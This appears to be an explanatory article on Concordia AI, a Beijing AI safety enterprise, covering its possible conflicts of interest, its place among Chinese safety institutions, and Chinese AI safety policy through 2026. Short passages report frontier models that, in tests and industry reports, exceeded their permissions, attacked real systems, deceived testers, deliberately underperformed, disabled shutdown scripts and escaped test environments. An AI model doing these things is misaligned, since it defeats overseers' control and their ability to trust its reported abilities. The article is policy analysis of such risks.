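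In 2024 Concordia claimed independence from government, which is different from independence from the companies it rates. It has acknowledged consulting for companies in the places where several of the rated developers operate. It has not named these clients in its disclosure, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether any of them is a rated developer. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Z.AI, which both build models, have each written a framework with Concordia, but this does not prove that any payment was involved.

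A partnership can still affect judgment. An organization that relies on developers for access and co-authors has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. It could also be tempted to overstate risks, because alarming ratings may create demand for safety advice.

Concordia's reports include some criticism of Chinese AI developers. In 2024, before the ratings existed, *The State of AI Safety in China* examined what Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) and DeepSeek had disclosed about their models. It found efforts to make models follow users' intentions and to prevent toxic content, but no testing for more dangerous capabilities. Zhipu's chief scientist had spoken of work on "superalignment", methods for keeping very advanced AI in line with human values, but the company had published no research on it. Concordia judged that DeepSeek-V2 lacked concrete safety measures. It also reported a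 claim by the financial technology company Ant Group that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics, but warned that this was difficult to verify.

Concordia later co-authored work with two of the developers it had criticized, which suggests it could publish unwelcome findings without losing access to Chinese developers. But its criticism from 2024 is weak evidence of how freely it would write about those developers now that it works with them.

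Concordia's ratings have also been unfavourable to some Chinese models, including Tencent's Hunyuan. Nathan Labenz, the American host of The Cognitive Revolution, used Concordia's scores for 47 models after a trip to China that he says he paid for himself. In *Nathan Goes to China*, he concludes that Chinese safeguards are weaker than the leading American ones, and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead. A second source also ranks American safeguards above Chinese ones.

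That agreement is better evidence than Concordia's willingness to criticize, because the second source presumably has different sponsors and contacts. It makes a general bias in favour of Chinese models unlikely, but special treatment for one client could easily go undetected. A rater could give one company a slightly better score, or delay a bad result until after a product launch, without changing the overall order of American and Chinese developers.

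A common safeguard is to keep the people who advise companies apart from those who rate them. The listing for the Beijing biosecurity job, *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, suggests that Concordia does not fully separate research from consulting, because the new employee would do research and also support "team initiatives including consulting". But the listing does not mention Concordia's biology ratings, and the researcher might not work on them.

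Concordia could answer most of these doubts without publishing its accounts. It would only need to identify each rated developer that had paid it in the past year and say whether anyone who advised that developer had also worked on its score. Readers could then compare the scores of clients and non-clients.

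## Where Concordia AI stands among AI safety organizations

Most Chinese organizations that work on AI safety belong to the state or have close ties to it. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) looked for government-linked Chinese bodies doing the same work as the British and American AI safety institutes, which study and test advanced AI for their governments. China had no such institute at the time, but several organizations were each doing part of the job. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) updated these findings for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. The table lists the main bodies they describe and adds Concordia for comparison.

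| Organization | What it is | Does it test models? | Main role in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Think tank inside the industry ministry | Yes | Testing, and guiding industry |
| TC260 | Standards committee under the internet regulator | No | Standards and risk frameworks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Yes | Technical research and safety tests |
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | State-backed laboratory | Yes | Meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists |
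| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | No | Policy research and dialogue |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Safety institute for the city | Apparently | Research and testing |
| CnAISDA | Network of existing institutions | Only through its members | Representing China abroad |
| Concordia AI | Social enterprise | Yes | Advice, risk ratings and reports in English |

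### The Chinese organizations

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has run third-party tests of AI since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform checks models' answers for gender bias, violent content and breaches of "public order and morality". It also checks for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which Elmgren and Guest thought might reflect concern about loss of control. They suspected that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps sell a product.

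By October 2026, CAICT was also testing how models behave when they can use tools and networks. Hu Naying, a safety official there, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) ("a warning about AI overstepping its bounds") that some frontier models had exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems in CAICT's tests. Hu added that this happened under particular test conditions and that such incidents did not prove AI was generally out of control.

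TC260 has more influence over the rules. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, and writes many of the technical standards for AI.

The two state-backed laboratories develop models themselves, so they have engineers and computing power that a policy group lacks. Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench tests, among other things, whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. BAAI has its own testing platform, but Elmgren and Guest thought it contributed most by bringing people together. It co-hosted the 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists whose red lines Tse cited in Seoul.

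Tsinghua's strength is its connections. Xue Lan, who leads its Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The institute's honorary chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) holds Track 2 talks on AI with Brookings. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

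### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted publicly in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Singer and colleagues were most surprised to find among them the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry, which had done little work on AI. They suggested it might provide administrative support, or speak for industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

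Each member of CnAISDA keeps its own identity and continues its own work. This arrangement suited the government because it did not require choosing one institution over the others. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. The British institute had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA lacked the structure to test frontier models itself, though some of its members tested them. It mainly represented China in international discussions and also advised the government.

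CnAISDA may have become less important since then. In September 2026 TC260 named the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, as a platform for international work on AI safety. If that organization becomes China's main channel for this work, CnAISDA will have a smaller role.

Concordia AI does not appear to be a member of the network. Singer and colleagues mention it once, as Kwan Yee Ng's employer and an organization that had begun convening safety discussions in China, but do not name it among the members they discuss. In its summary of the launch, Concordia AI credited "leading Chinese institutions" and did not count itself among them. It would also be an unusual member, since the network brings together universities, state-backed research centres and ministry institutes.

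### What Concordia has and lacks

Concordia has no official authority, so it cannot issue a standard or keep a product off the market. It has sometimes made up for this by working with an official body. In March 2024, for example, Concordia and CAICT jointly asked for examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risks, such as model evaluations, security controls and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

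Concordia AI's monitoring platform gives it some testing capacity, but a state laboratory can also draw on experience building models. Concordia is more open about its testing. It publishes comparative results for named model families in English, whereas Singer and colleagues found that the quality and nature of the tests by CnAISDA's members were sometimes unclear.

Concordia AI writes regularly in English about Chinese AI policy and includes findings that Chinese companies would not welcome. This is less common for an organization in Beijing than simply publishing in English. TC260 released its latest safety framework in Chinese and English, and in mid-2025 CnAISDA's website seemed to exist only in English.

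Concordia's foreign contacts are a clearer strength. The United States has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations. Elmgren and Guest thought another state laboratory, Peng Cheng, was a less suitable foreign partner because of its close links to the Chinese military. Concordia is not part of a ministry and does not build frontier models, so working with it should raise fewer of these concerns. However, an agreement with Concordia does not commit anyone in the Chinese government.

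Concordia's 2024 claim to be China's only social enterprise in the field is plausible, because every other organization in the table is a state body, a university institute or a network of such institutions. But Elmgren and Guest searched only for government-linked bodies, so their survey would have missed a small private organization.

### Comparisons abroad

Tse told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that Concordia has no exact equivalent. FAR.AI, Concordia's partner in the 2026 workshop, came up in the interview as a comparison. Both organizations test models and organize meetings between researchers, but FAR.AI mainly does technical research, including looking for ways around models' safeguards. Concordia spends much more of its effort on Chinese standards, advising companies and explaining China to foreigners. FAR.AI is a non-profit that relies mainly on grants, while Concordia has disclosed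 income from consulting.

GovAI, where Tse was once a policy affiliate, shares more of Concordia's interest in policy. It is now an independent non-profit that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, and it trains people for careers in the field. Concordia does less academic research and works more directly with developers. GovAI relies mainly on philanthropic grants, so it does not need to sell advice to AI companies.

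Tse's answer is therefore fair. In Britain and the United States, separate organizations do much of the testing, policy research and convening that Concordia combines. China has few independent groups to share the work, which may be why one small organization does so much of it.

### Explaining China to foreigners

Foreign analysts use both Concordia's analysis and the primary material it posts. Elmgren and Guest described Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent Chinese voice on severe AI risks, including loss of control, based on a video of his remarks that Concordia had posted online. Labenz relied on Concordia's safety scores when he compared Chinese and American models.

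The newsletter also tells foreigners what Chinese experts are arguing about. In May 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, Wagner and Lindblad (2026), in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, summarized four Chinese views:

- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She proposed narrow cooperation, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents.
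- Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, wanted to extend an existing understanding that humans must control nuclear weapons. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries needed to agree on red lines.
- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but said China would not accept frameworks that the United States defined alone.
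- The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States had the capacity and influence to lead the world towards effective governance.

Wagner and Lindblad made clear that these views were not government policy. But all four favoured some cooperation, and two came from the same Tsinghua centre, so readers would learn little from them about Chinese officials or scholars who think such talks are a mistake.

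It is also uncertain how much these experts influence policy. Singer and colleagues describe academics as important carriers of policy ideas in China, and several of those behind CnAISDA advise senior officials. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, by contrast, describes a government that has become much more cautious about AI governance while academics continue to debate it, often with limited influence on policy. If that is right, even an accurate summary of expert opinion could mislead foreigners about what Beijing will do.

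### Does China take AI safety seriously?

In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, published in *Time* in August 2025, Tse argued that Chinese leaders care about AI safety and see it as something that lets them develop AI faster. He quoted Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, who had said that a driver without reliable brakes cannot accelerate with confidence. Tse was responding to American policymakers and technologists who, he said, argued that China does not care about AI safety, so rules would only slow the United States down and help China win.

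He supported this with evidence from policy, enforcement and research:

- In April 2025 Xi chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, a top body of the Communist Party, and warned of "unprecedented" risks.
- China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.
- Regulators required safety assessments before the release of generative AI, and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market.
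- China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.
- The number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year.

Tse took the figure for standards from Concordia's own research. He also called it a missed opportunity that American and Chinese officials had not met to discuss AI risks since May 2024.

The evidence refutes the claim that China does not care about AI safety at all. It is less persuasive to someone who accepts that China's leaders are worried but doubts that its companies would hold back a profitable model. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports that doubt. It reports that DeepSeek had done no documented safety testing before it released the weights of its v3.2 model, and that none of the leading Chinese companies had published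 a safety policy. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent were among 17 companies that had signed a Chinese set of safety commitments. The post also argues that Beijing already has the legal tools to make companies adopt safety policies, so their weak safety practices could improve.

Concordia has made some of the same criticisms. When China added an AI provision to its Cybersecurity Law, Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* described the change as mainly a policy signal that created no binding obligations for developers. It interpreted the provision as part of a strategy of adding AI rules to existing laws instead of passing a single AI law. This partly answers the critics, since China can have AI rules without a single AI law, but a provision that does not bind developers is still weak evidence about how companies behave.

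Some of Tse's evidence may also concern a different kind of safety from the one his American readers had in mind. Singer and colleagues found that the assessments required by China's 2023 rules on generative AI focused mainly on politically sensitive content. Elmgren and Guest point out that an early draft of TC260's technical standard for testing generative AI mentioned catastrophic risks such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of the more authoritative national version did not. Concordia had warned readers about the double meaning of the Chinese term for safety in its 2024 survey, but Tse did not separate the two meanings when he listed his evidence in *Time*.

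Not all Chinese institutions rank the dangers of AI as Concordia does. After Tse's article appeared, Concordia AI reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank was not indifferent to AI safety in general, since it also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia included the ranking among its newsletter's key takeaways even though it was inconvenient for Tse's argument.

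### What changed in 2026

Official Chinese statements moved closer to Tse's position in 2026. At WAIC in July, Xi spoke publicly about loss of control, which DigiChina identified as his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically. In September, soon after the CAC flagged loss of control and biological risks, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC guided the work and that the CAC's data and technology centre was among the bodies that took part in the drafting.

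In its new framework, TC260 described some risks much as Concordia might. It wrote that models could acquire system permissions without authorization, deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It cited industry reports of models that had disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse in tests or broken out of a test environment into real systems. In the preface, it asked whether AI that improves itself might develop at a speed or in a direction that people can't predict and control. These passages make it much harder to argue that Chinese officials use "safety" to mean only censorship and data protection.

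But the older concerns remain. The framework calls innovation in AI the "first priority", and its long list of risks includes illegal content and foreign export controls. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous version was not binding but could give an early indication of future standards and perhaps regulations. The official announcement of the third version mentions no new legal duties or penalties.

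The meaning of "control" is also open to dispute. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that human control of AI in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the CAC. DigiChina notes that "controllability" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It considers Xi's use of "loss of control" new and thinks the phrase probably refers to AI systems that go wrong, but it is unsure whether China's leaders are worried about alignment. The framework gives examples of models that resist shutdown and deceive testers, which suggests that at least the regulator's experts are worried about it.

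Company practice is still the hardest part of Tse's case to establish. Concordia could point to Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3. In October, Concordia also reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Kimi, a Chinese model family, had new limits on its use for cyberattacks. These are changes in practice, but they are individual cases. Hu Naying of CAICT wrote the same month that China still needed better methods for testing dangerous autonomous abilities and monitoring models after release. Hu also called for follow-up tests to check that developers had fixed problems, so that safety requirements would not remain "on paper".

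Tse's call for new talks has been partly met. The agreement in May 2026 was meant to end a two-year gap in official discussions of AI risk. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks and said their aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That aim is narrower than the agenda of most of the Chinese experts Concordia quoted. In September, a column in Jewish World Review still described the talks as something that might happen that month.

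Even regular meetings might achieve little. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the two leaders can open a channel, but that agencies must then be able to evaluate models, agree on thresholds and act on the results. As Singer and colleagues described it in 2025, CnAISDA could not do that on its own. Concordia could help with tests and technical vocabulary, but it has no power to carry out an agreement.

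Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the most important decisions to come from within each country, but argues that talks between them could still make AI systems safer in both and help each side learn which precautions the other takes. Concordia already provides some of this information about precautions to foreign readers, and it can continue even if the official talks stall.
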